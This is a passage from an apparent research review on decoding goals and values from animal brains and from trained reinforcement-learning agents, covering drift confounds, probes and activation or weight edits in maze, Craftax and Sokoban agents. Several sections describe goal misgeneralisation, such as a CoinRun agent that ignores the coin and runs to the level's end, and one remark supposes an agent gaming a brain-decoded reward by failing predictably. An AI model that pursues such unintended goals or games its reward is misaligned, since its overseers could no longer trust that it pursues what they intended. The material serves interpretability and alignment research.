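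The method then finds the weighted mixes of neurons, called axes, that best capture each part. In the rats, the main goal axis accounted for 4.9% of the variance and the two main position axes for 40.1%. The goal axis was almost at right angles to the position axes. Decoding the goal from the position axes worked hardly better than chance, and decoding position from the goal axis worked poorly. The goal's small share of the variance doesn't by itself prevent decoding, since a decoder relies on a consistent difference, not necessarily a large one.

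Golipour and colleagues use "goal state" for the set of wells that give reward in the current block, not the well the rat is heading for. They also recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus reuniens, which links that cortex to the hippocampus, and couldn't decode the next destination from either region at the start of a run. The goal state is therefore closer to a reward function for the block than to a current target. It could also be a memory of which block this is.

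A rat that expects water somewhere else might run differently, so the researchers checked whether the signal persisted while the rat was still. They cut each session into 2-second pieces, trained a decoder on a random sample of them regardless of what the rat was doing, and tested it on the rest. The decoder identified the set of wells 71% of the time from CA1 and 75% from each of the other two regions, and did about as well when the rats were drinking as when they were running. After the wells changed, its output switched within one or two laps.

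Half of a rat's drinking stops are at the middle well, which is in a different place in block 2, so a decoder could identify the block at those stops from place alone. Place can't fully explain the result, though, because decoding stayed largely stable all along the track. The signal also appeared before a rat set off, in bursts of about 50 milliseconds during which the cells fired in the order of a path along the track. From a single burst, the decoder identified the set of wells 60% of the time, compared with 55% in a control analysis.

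To test causation, the researchers used light to silence the nucleus reuniens in four rats. Decoding of the goal state from CA1 fell from 72.8% to 65.6%, while decoding of position didn't change significantly. The nucleus therefore contributes to the goal signal but not to the map. The rats still performed the task correctly 86.5% of the time, compared with 89.5% without the light, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they relied on the CA1 signal to choose a well, weakening it should have made them worse. Enough of the signal may have survived the silencing, but earlier work on the same maze found that rats perform well even after damage to the hippocampus. So nothing in this task indicates that the rats use the signal to choose a well. Golipour and colleagues suggest that it helps with planning, which may matter more in complicated surroundings.

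The experimenter can also mislabel what the animal is trying to do. Bähner, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species*, had rats work out which of eight simple rules earned a reward, such as pressing the lever under the light or always pressing the left one. The rats followed one rule for about 14 trials, then tried another, and typically went through seven of the eight. A decoder trained on the rewarded rule would mislabel much of this behavior. The researchers instead inferred from each rat's choices which rule it was testing, and found signs of that rule in its prefrontal activity. They found similar signals in people.

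### When drift looks like a goal

Recordings change slowly for reasons unrelated to the task, such as electrodes shifting or animals getting tired, full or bored. Suppose the goal is A in block 1, B in block 2 and A again in block 3, and a neuron unrelated to the goal fires at 2, 3 and 4 spikes per second in those blocks. An experimenter who ran only the first two blocks would think the neuron fired more in block 2 because the goal was B. With the third block included, its average rate is 3 for both goals.

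An A-B-A design cancels steady drift in this way, but it doesn't cancel irregular drift. Here are four irrelevant neurons whose rates go up or down by 1 at each change of block:

| Neuron | Block 1 (A) | Block 2 (B) | Block 3 (A) | Apparent preference for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A decoder trained to distinguish B from A will rely on neurons 3 and 4. The activity of those two neurons is identical in blocks 1 and 3 and different in block 2, just as it would be if they encoded the goal.

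This weakens one of the main results from the rats, that the brain appeared to return to an earlier state when the old well came back. Along the goal axis, blocks 1 and 2 were 3.73 arbitrary units apart, while blocks 1 and 3 were only 1.91 apart. But Golipour and colleagues fitted that axis to separate block 2 from blocks 1 and 3 pooled together, which favours cells like neurons 3 and 4, so drift alone could make the first distance larger.

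A comparison that doesn't depend on a fitted axis is more convincing. Across all four neurons in the table, block 1 differs more from block 3 than from block 2, because the rates have had longer to drift. In the rats, however, the activity of cells without a clear preferred place in block 1 correlated more strongly with their activity in block 3 (0.34) than in block 2 (0.23). Place cells showed the same pattern, but the researchers had selected them partly for being stable between blocks 1 and 3.

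Golipour and colleagues also cut single blocks into three consecutive parts, labelled them A-B-A, and trained the decoder on these meaningless labels. The decoder did worse on them than on labels that marked a real change of wells. This control probably underestimates drift, since the parts of one block are closer together in time than whole blocks. A stricter test would train the decoder on blocks 1 and 2 alone, then check which of the two it matched to block 3.

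### How often the standard test goes wrong

Drift is a bigger danger in studies of value, because value changes slowly as an animal learns. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated an animal choosing between two actions whose chances of reward changed over four blocks. They also simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted randomly, typically by 0.1 spikes per second between trials. They then applied the standard test, in which a neuron is classified as encoding an action's value if its spike count correlates significantly with the value of exactly one of the two actions.

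Of the wandering neurons, 42% passed the test, when just under 10% should pass by chance. The pass rate was also 42% for simulated neurons that did encode an action's value. A laboratory that got this result could not tell from it which kind of neuron it had recorded.

The test goes wrong because it treats every trial as independent evidence. After 100 trials, a typical drifting neuron's firing rate has changed by 0.1 × √100 = 1 spike per second. If the rate has risen from 2 to 3, its averages over 20 trials before and 20 trials after will differ by about two standard errors, which is roughly the threshold for significance. But that difference reflects a single drift, not 20 separate responses to value. Running the four blocks twice didn't reduce the number of false positives.

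Real neurons gave similar results. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired recordings with values from simulated sessions that the animals had never experienced. In a monkey's motor cortex, 36% of neurons passed the test, as did 23% in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. These figures are comparable to those reported for the striatum.

They propose two remedies. An experimenter with old data can compare a neuron's fit to the values in its own session with its fit to values from other days, and accept the neuron only if its own session clearly fits better. When they did this with 214 neurons from the basal ganglia of rats, the share that appeared to encode an action's value fell from 32% to 3.6%. For new experiments, they suggest changing the odds at random from trial to trial, with a colour to show the animal which odds apply. Once the animal has learned the colours, the experimenter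 tests the neurons against the odds. Slow drift in a neuron's activity can't track odds that change at random. In simulations, this design identified 59% of the true value neurons and let through no more drifting neurons than expected by chance. They also tested repeating blocks and discarding neurons that differed between identical ones, which is close to the reasoning behind A-B-A, but this still let through too many drifting neurons.

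Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* with a reanalysis of their own recordings from eight brain areas in rats. They argue that comparing a neuron's activity with action values from other days may be too strict a test for a task like theirs. The better side always switched at the start of a block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials, so the values from different days tended to rise and fall either together or in opposition. Even the activity of a neuron that truly encoded value would therefore fit the values from many other days well.

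Their alternative is to scramble the neuron's activity. A computer splits the activity over a session into slow and fast waves, then shifts the timing of each wave at random without changing its strength. The scrambled copy drifts about as much as the original but has no relation to the task. A neuron passes if its activity tracks value better than nearly all of its scrambled copies do. Significant numbers of neurons passed in seven of the eight areas, all except the dorsolateral striatum. In several areas, value signals also passed the comparison with other days. Drift therefore can't explain all the value signals in the literature, though it has probably inflated many published percentages.

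A neuron that passes a test for value may still encode something else. An animal can learn without computing values, by becoming more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner of this kind, with neurons that encoded only its policy, meaning its probability of choosing action 1. The standard test classed 38% of these neurons as encoding the value of one action. The policy correlates with the fitted values of both actions, in opposite directions, but because the neurons are noisy, often only one correlation reaches significance.

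The sum of the two values helps to distinguish these cases. If both options improve by the same amount, an animal that compares them has no reason to change its policy, but a neuron that encodes the value of one option should change its firing. Shin and colleagues found neurons that tracked the sum, others that tracked the difference, and many that tracked some mixture. In the rats, the sum signal was stronger than the difference signal in every area. A decoder that mainly picks up the sum would show how much reward a rat expects overall, but not which way it will turn.

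### Predicting a monkey's choice from value signals

Much of the work on value concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025), in *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, tested whether an assistive device could one day use signals from this area to infer what its user prefers. They used recordings from two monkeys over 23 sessions, averaging about 28 neurons and 630 trials per session. On every trial, the monkey looked at two pictures one after the other and pressed a lever to choose one. Each picture stood for one to five drops of juice, and some different-looking pictures were worth the same amount.

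The decoder was a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It received spike counts from 0.2 seconds before to 0.4 seconds after the monkey looked at the second picture, and predicted whether the monkey would choose the first or second picture. Rouse and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. They concede that ordinary supervised training would also have worked for such a simple task. Because the pictures changed at random from trial to trial, drift is less of a concern here.

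The decoder predicted held-out choices better than chance, even though it was trained on an average of only 126 real trials, plus noisy copies of them. It also beat chance when the two pictures were worth the same amount of juice. Rouse and colleagues infer that it detects trial-to-trial changes in the monkey's subjective sense of value. It might instead detect the decision, because the recording window extends past the point when the monkey has all the information it needs, and, according to *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, some orbitofrontal cells in monkeys encode which juice the animal has chosen rather than what each one is worth.

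On easy trials, the monkeys almost always took the larger reward, but the decoder was right far less often. The recorded neurons evidently contained only some of the information behind the choice. Rouse and colleagues suggest recording more neurons or recording from other brain areas.

They also tried to predict choices sooner by adding a module that forecast the next fraction of a second of neural activity. Forecasting alone didn't help. When they gave the module the identity of the picture the monkey was looking at, accuracy was high no matter how little of the recording the decoder received. Early in the trial, removing the part of the decoder that read the real recording directly made little difference. This method might be useful in a device, but it is a poor way to discover what a monkey wants, because anyone who knows which pictures are on the screen can work out the better choice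 without recording from the brain. Probes of artificial networks can mislead in a similar way, by recovering information that was already in the network's input.

A value decoder may also fail when the animal responds with a different part of its body. Giarrocco and Averbeck (2026), in *Embodied reinforcement learning in the primate cortico-basal ganglia system*, recorded from eight brain regions while monkeys learned which pictures led to reward, making some choices with an eye movement and others by reaching. The activity patterns that encoded value were largely different between the two movements, even in regions that researchers had thought encoded value the same way for any movement. A decoder trained on one kind of movement recovered much less information about value when tested on the other.

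In a simplified brain, ten cells might fire more for better pictures when the monkey responds with its eyes, and ten other cells when it reaches. A decoder trained on eye movements would give weight only to the first ten. Once the monkey started reaching, the decoder's output would hardly vary with the value of the pictures, and an experimenter might conclude that the monkey no longer cared which picture it got. Training on both kinds of movement would avoid that mistake for those movements, but the decoder could still fail on others.

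### Are there values in the brain at all?

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, consider a more radical possibility, that the brain doesn't represent value. Part of their argument rests on what economists mean by value. If a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or two drops of apple juice, an economist would say that it values grape twice as much. That number summarises a pattern of choices, and the monkey could produce the pattern without any cell encoding the number. Similarly, the simulated learner that has only a policy never computes a value, yet a researcher can fit values to its choices and find neurons that correlate with them.

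Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, describe an alternative view in which the orbitofrontal cortex represents the structure of a task or environment, which the brain uses to predict outcomes, including their value. They point out that animals don't need it for simple choices between options whose values they have experienced directly.

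Other evidence, however, goes beyond a correlation with choices. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes experiments in which orbitofrontal neurons responded to a smell that signalled a particular juice. The response weakened after the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. The smell hadn't changed, so the neurons must have been sensitive to more than its identity. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* cites a study of people trading money against pictures of attractive faces, in which activity in part of the same region tracked the rate at which they exchanged one for the other.

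Electrical stimulation provides the most direct evidence. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) describes two experiments on rhesus monkeys. A weak current raised the value of individual offers, as inferred from the monkeys' choices, and so biased those choices in a predictable direction. For instance, if a monkey had been indifferent between grape juice and two drops of apple juice, and a current raised the value of the grape juice, it would take more than two drops of apple to make the monkey indifferent again. A strong current made choices more erratic because it disrupted both the calculation of values and the comparison between them. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) later found that stimulation could disrupt the comparison without changing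 the values of the offers.

Experiments that inactivate the orbitofrontal cortex have given conflicting results. In rats, inactivating the medial part did not affect economic choices (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*), and the same group had earlier found a similar result for the lateral part. But in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, inactivating the lateral orbital area disrupted choices between juices. Differences in species and training may explain some of this. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* adds that several other regions also contain value signals and affect choices when manipulated, so an animal may be able to manage without any one of them.

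The stimulation results are good evidence that monkeys use orbitofrontal activity when they choose, but weaker evidence that this activity represents value. A current that drew the monkey's attention to an offer, or directly made it more likely to choose that offer, could produce the same bias. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein make this objection to similar experiments in the striatum, arguing that changing an animal's policy doesn't show that the neurons encode the values of its actions.

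How well a decoder transfers depends on how the brain represents value. If the brain has a general scale of value, a decoder trained on choices between juices should also work for food, new pictures and different movements. If value is only a summary of choices in one task, the decoder will need retraining for each new task. Giarrocco and Averbeck's finding suggests that retraining will be needed, at least for different movements. Rouse and colleagues leave the test with unfamiliar pictures to future work.

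### Reading a person's response to a machine

Researchers usually have to record human brain activity through the skull, as in the fNIRS work mentioned earlier. Engineers already train AI systems on human feedback such as ratings. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues want to replace the ratings with brain signals, so that a person would only have to watch the agent (*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, 2025). They recruited 25 people and excluded two from the analysis. The participants watched or controlled an agent in three settings: a robot arm placing a block, a spacecraft landing between flags, and the game *Flappy Bird*.

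When participants only watched, the agent began each attempt playing well, but at a random moment it might switch to playing badly for the rest of the attempt. The researchers labelled each window of 5 to 7 seconds by how the agent was behaving at the window's end, then trained decoders to predict the label from the blood signal.

The decoders were scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of windows assigned to a class that belonged there) and recall (the share of windows in that class that the decoder found). The average F1 was 67% for distinguishing good from bad performance and 46% for distinguishing good, mediocre and worst-case performance. Random guessing between equally common classes would score about 50% and 33%. Decoders trained on other people's data improved by 17% with two classes and 41% with three after calibration with a small sample of the wearer's own data.

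The labels came from the agent's programmed behaviour, not from viewers' opinions of it. Viewers may have disapproved when the agent failed, but they may also have been surprised or just seen something different on the screen. For example, the robot's worst-case behaviour included jerky movements and dropping the block. When participants controlled the agent themselves, poor performance could have coincided with greater mental effort. Timing could also have helped distinguish good windows from bad ones, because the bad windows always came later within an attempt and fNIRS signals change slowly.

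Santaniello and colleagues did not use the decoders to train an agent. If someone did, random errors in the decoded reward would tend to average out over many attempts, but consistent errors would not. If the decoder mostly detected surprise, an agent could earn a high reward by failing smoothly and predictably.

The decoders also leave out what the viewer wants. Someone who hoped to see the spacecraft crash would be pleased by a landing that the researchers had labelled worst-case. To test whether a decoder responds to how well events suit the viewer, an experimenter could pay half the viewers for each safe landing and the other half for each crash. If it does, its output for the same crash should differ between the groups.

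## Testing the methods on trained agents whose reward is known

Researchers rarely have a separate record of an animal's goals to check a decoder against. With artificial agents, they know at least the training reward, and they can read and edit every activation. The review *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) therefore recommends using artificial networks to check whether existing experimental tools provide meaningful insights.

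### Neuroscience on a computer chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran an early check of this kind on the MOS 6502, a chip that was used in the Apple I and that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors as it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and studied it with standard neuroscience methods.

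One of these was the lesion study, in which researchers disable part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others, so a careless observer might conclude that one of these transistors was specific to Donkey Kong.

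Each transistor helps with some tiny operation, such as adding two digits, and none is specialised for *Donkey Kong*. If a transistor matters only when an addition carries a 1 into a particular column, losing it will stop only the games that make such an addition. Games differ in their programs, which the chip reads from memory.

Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods found real structure in the data but fell far short of explaining how the chip processes information, and that more data wouldn't have helped. They think the lesions might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. A chip that follows instructions is a poor model of an agent that has learned to pursue something, so their result doesn't show that the same methods would miss a goal, though it does show that an intervention can selectively disrupt one behaviour even when producing that behaviour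 isn't the function of the part that was changed.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish to turn this kind of check into a scoring system. Each candidate model gets one score for predicting the fish's neural activity, including under a new kind of stimulus, and another for recovering how the simulated neurons influence each other. A model that predicts activity well through the wrong mechanism would do badly on the second score.

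### Why the training reward isn't an answer key

To score a goal decoder in the same way, researchers would need to know the agent's real objective. The training reward is only a guess at it, as in the earlier example, where an agent was rewarded for reaching doors but learned to reach red things. When an agent competently pursues an unintended goal like this in a new environment, researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent that just gets stuck has lost its capability, which is a different kind of failure.

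*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which described the maze agent that ignored the cheese, also reports on an agent trained to play CoinRun, a game in which the player runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

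The agent had an actor and a critic, like the model of birdsong learning. The critic gave high values to places near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. Value peaked just before the wall, so an agent guided by value should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got that far. Someone decoding value from this agent would have concluded that it wanted to reach the wall, but its behaviour suggested it wanted to go right, and the training reward was for the coin.

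"Go right" could be just a habit, so the paper also proposes a test for whether a policy is directed at a goal. The test compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent were pursuing some goal with its probability under an arbitrary rule for choosing moves. In a small grid, an agent that went to where the goal used to be took a path that was millions of times more probable if it was pursuing a goal. For a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the arbitrary rule fitted better. The calculation has to consider every possible goal, so it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

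Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* changes how training weighs rare cases. If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 1,000, an agent that always goes to the corner loses only 0.001 points on average, which ordinary training may never correct. But in that one maze it falls a full point short of the best possible score, and this full point counts when training minimises the worst expected shortfall, called regret. The paper proves that an agent close to the optimum on this measure will not misgeneralise in the way an agent close to the best average score can. In its experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find such an agent.

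In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether they could predict the objective an agent learns from its training. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Most agents then had a second round of training, often with a different goal object. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, running each pair 100 times and counting how often the agent reached each object first.

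They gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores set the probability of choosing one object over the other, as in the Boltzmann model. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often, although training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences about unfamiliar objects.

The preferences also depended on the order of training. An agent was still attracted to features of its first goal after it had trained on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and was slower to value the second goal's new features. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, even for types of training the model wasn't fitted to.

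These agents usually followed shape rather than colour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, however, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually followed colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line. The bias therefore varies between set-ups, and a researcher shouldn't assume it in advance. Researchers need to test a decoder against both the reward used to train the agent and what the agent does when the candidate goals are in different places.

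### Looking for goals in a Craftax agent

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a search for the goals of an agent that could have been pursuing many things. The agent played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. It earned rewards for achievements, many of which depend on others. Making a pickaxe, for example, requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect each other. It trained for a billion steps and could use stored past observations.

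The author first looked for a current goal in the activations, using linear probes, which multiply each activation by a number and add up the results. The probes tried to predict four things:

- the next achievement the agent would complete
- the next type of item it would gather
- the next item it would craft
- the next square in view it would interact with.

The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes trained on what the game showed the agent at that moment. The agent's surroundings and inventory often made its next step obvious. The author then used the directions found by the probes to push the activations towards other goals, but this didn't make the agent pursue them.

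The author's other approach was to look for goals in the weights:

1. Train the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, while penalising changes to its weights.
2. Find the weights that changed most, and copy only those into the original agent.
3. Measure how much of the new reward the original agent now earns.

Four of the 12 new rewards were for hunting a particular creature (cows, snails, zombies or skeletons), four were for gathering coal, iron, stone or wood, two were for making torches or arrows, and two were for placing stone on water or lava. Copying 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained one.

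The author also checked whether these weights were consistently linked to each reward. Retraining on the same reward with five different random seeds changed many of the same weights, whereas randomly chosen sets of weights would have shared almost none. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, which requires similar skills. When the author copied the weights for two rewards at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

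So a small edit changed what the agent pursued, which the probe directions had failed to do. The author hesitates to call the edited weights a goal and thinks they may just strengthen reflexes, such as approaching coal when it is visible. Except for the two stone-placing rewards, every reward was for something the agent had already earned points for doing once, so it may have started doing familiar things more often. Making a torch takes several steps, but the agent already knew them.

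A harder test would put the cows behind rock, so the agent needed a pickaxe to reach them. An agent that only had stronger reflexes would attack cows only when it happened to meet them. Fetching a pickaxe to reach them would be much better evidence that the agent was pursuing cows. The method also can't direct the agent at an arbitrary goal, because each set of weights comes from training on one reward. The author suggests this may matter less for agents built on language models, which may already have learned about almost any goal.

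### What the baseline rules out

A probe's accuracy is evidence of a goal only if it exceeds the raw-observation baseline. Suppose the next item an agent will craft can be predicted from its inventory 85% of the time. A probe trained on the activations could also score 85% if they contained a copy of the inventory, even if they encoded no intention.

But it isn't evidence against a goal either. The agent might work out its goal from the inventory, represent it, and use it to choose its actions, and both probes would still score 85%. The author concludes that the activations contain no additional information about goals. That would be true by definition of any network without memory, since it computes everything from the current observation and can only make that information easier to read.

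The tie is more informative here because this agent has a memory. If it had decided 50 steps earlier to look for coal, its activations could reveal this even when nothing on the screen did. The result suggests that the agent rarely made such commitments, or that a linear probe couldn't detect them.

A linear probe can miss information that is plainly there. Imagine two units that can each be at +1 or −1. The agent hunts cows when they match and looks for coal when they differ:

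| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Cows |
| −1 | −1 | Cows |
| +1 | −1 | Coal |
| −1 | +1 | Coal |

Neither unit predicts the goal by itself, and no weighted sum of the two separates cows from coal. Their product does, so a non-linear probe could decode the goal perfectly. But a non-linear probe might also compute the agent's next action itself, so the researcher would have to give the baseline probe the same flexibility.

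A goal can also be in the weights without appearing in the activations. Suppose one unit is active when a cow is visible and another when coal is visible. The network multiplies the first by 0.2 and the second by 1, then approaches whichever object gets the higher score. When both are visible, it approaches the coal. If we change the 0.2 to 2, it approaches the cow instead. The two units respond exactly as before because they depend only on what is visible, so a probe would find no change. This would explain why editing the Craftax agent's weights changed its behaviour but editing its activations did not.

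The labels may also be wrong. An agent on its way to mine iron might pick up some wood, and the probe's label for the agent's target would then be wood.

Linear probes can still find goals in a transformer that has to keep track of them. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a six-layer transformer on records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid, without labelling the subgoals. The accuracy of probes for the current subgoal rose from about 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network, so the network must have made the subgoal easier to read. But in these recordings the network was processing behaviour it hadn't chosen, so the subgoal belonged to the agent that produced it.

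### Cheese channels and keys

Researchers have had more success editing the activations of other networks, but they may have edited something other than a goal. For a mouse looking for cheese, the location of the cheese is a *percept*, the route to it is a *plan*, and the *goal* is whatever makes the mouse head for cheese. Blocking a corridor should change the plan, and moving the cheese should change both the percept and the plan, but neither should change the goal.

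Each of the 11 cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues found in their maze network is a 16 by 16 grid whose cells correspond to parts of the maze. When they raised a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 activations at that stage of the network, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

They had only partial control over the agent. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average probability of each step on the direct path to a target, taken over all possible targets, was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong turn only about 1% of the time, although it could recover from its mistakes. The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from its usual route to the top-right corner.

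These edits show that the network does not avoid cheese, because it approached the false location instead of turning away. The channels represent the perceived location of the cheese, so the attraction must come from how the rest of the network responds to them.

That attraction depended on the situation. Three measures of distance correctly predicted whether the agent would choose the cheese or the corner in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing cheese. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. If the agent were planning the shortest route to the cheese, only the number of steps should matter, so the effect of straight-line distance looks more like a response to seeing cheese nearby.

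*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends this work to a game in which the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, before reaching a gem. Linear probes on the network's third layer identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy. This result needs to be compared with a probe trained on the raw observations, because the keys still on the screen reveal which one comes next. A probe on the whole first layer scored only 20%, but some single first-layer channels detected blue keys with over 90% accuracy, so at least some of the information was already present in that layer.

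The author then edited the activations in a maze with no locks, where the agent could go straight to any key or the gem. Without edits, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer made it choose the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around the maze after these edits.

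The edit may have changed the agent's apparent progress through the game rather than its preference between keys. In an ordinary game, activations are strongly negative in regions the agent hasn't visited yet, and rise towards zero as it collects each key. Raising all of them makes the network's state resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. That would make the edit more like changing a belief than a desire. This interpretation doesn't explain why lowering the activations sends the agent to the red key, and the author warns that large offsets may work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

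### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that was good at this game although its builders gave it no model of the game's rules to plan with. The network runs its three layers three times before each move.

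Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction could also be "never". The probes used only the 32 activations at the square in question, and they did far better than baselines given the raw observation of that square.

This baseline is easier to beat than the one in the Craftax study. Knowing that a square is empty helps very little in predicting whether a box will pass over it ten moves later, and the baseline improved considerably when it was also given the neighbouring squares. Still, to beat it, the network must have brought information from the rest of the board to that square, as working out a route requires. The predictions also improved when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, as if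 it had used the time to improve its plan.

They then designed levels with a short route and a long route. Without any edit, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. The edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edit with random directions of similar size.

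| Layer edited | Agent's route changed | With random directions | Box's route changed | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions gave very erratic results, perhaps because almost any large disturbance on the short route can make the agent leave it. The probes' directions worked much more reliably, especially in the last layer. This is strong evidence that the network uses what the probes decoded. But in every successful trial, the agent still put all the boxes on targets, so Bush and colleagues had changed its plan without changing its goal.

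Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed a network of the same design and found that they could read its plan without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 were path channels, which showed where boxes or the agent would move. When they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate at solving levels fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did this to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

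Editing the box channels made the agent take a different action 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than edits using probes for box movement (82.5%). Edits to four channels that pass on the agent's next move were the most effective, at 99.7%. Those channels are close to a motor command, so a near-perfect score on a causal test doesn't show that something is a goal.

Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the network builds its plans. It starts a path at each box and another at each target, then extends them one square at a time until they meet. When a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

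A few of the remaining channels mark where the targets are, which is a percept, like the location of the cheese. The connections that start and stop paths at every target come closest to a goal. Because every Sokoban level has the same objective, the network doesn't need a signal for which objective it is pursuing. Taufeeque and colleagues also strengthened the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4, and an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards could then solve a 40 by 40 level. The edit let the agent make longer plans, apparently in pursuit of the same goal.

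### Studying foraging agents like animals

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute took the approach that Jonas and Kording had used on a chip and applied it to agents that had learned to survive. The agents were recurrent networks in ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 squares with predators, lakes and patches of food that run out. An agent could see only 9 by 11 squares at a time, and each life began in an unfamiliar arena.

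The training reward at each step depended on four quantities, the agent's health, food, drink and energy:

R = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

Each sign is +1 if the quantity is above 5 and −1 if it is below. An agent with all four above 5 gets 0.5. With one below it gets 0.3, with two below 0.1, and with three below −0.1. According to the paper's text, the reward is positive only when all four are above the threshold, but the formula also gives a positive reward when one or two are below it.

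Simmons-Edler and colleagues first analysed the agents' movements. In a new arena, the agents explored in widening loops around their starting point, much as ants and bees do, then began to travel directly between patches they had found. A statistical model of their choices showed that they preferred to return to patches they had visited more recently, and to those where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. They also favoured patches where they had been less certain of their position.

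In a summary of the project for the institute, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) say that their methods identified the agents' "emergent goals". The real training reward has no terms for cows, predators or exploration. The analysis recovered how the agents kept themselves alive, but someone who treated the preferences as a reward function would conclude that the agents liked cows for their own sake. We could test whether they do by holding an agent's food level at 9. Eating would then bring no extra reward, so an agent that cared only about the four quantities should, after some retraining, lose interest in cows.

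The team also trained linear decoders on the network's 512 recurrent units. The decoders predicted an agent's position 50 to 100 steps later, and its position 50 to 100 steps earlier, better than a baseline that used how far agents typically move. The 2026 summary describes the prediction of future positions as a strong indicator of planning.

The decoders' ability to predict future positions may reflect planning, but an agent's present position also helps predict where it will be soon. The decoders could read future positions relative to the starting point but not relative to the agent, as we would expect if they relied mainly on its present position. A better baseline would be a decoder given the agent's current position and direction of travel, which would show whether adding the network's activity improved the prediction.

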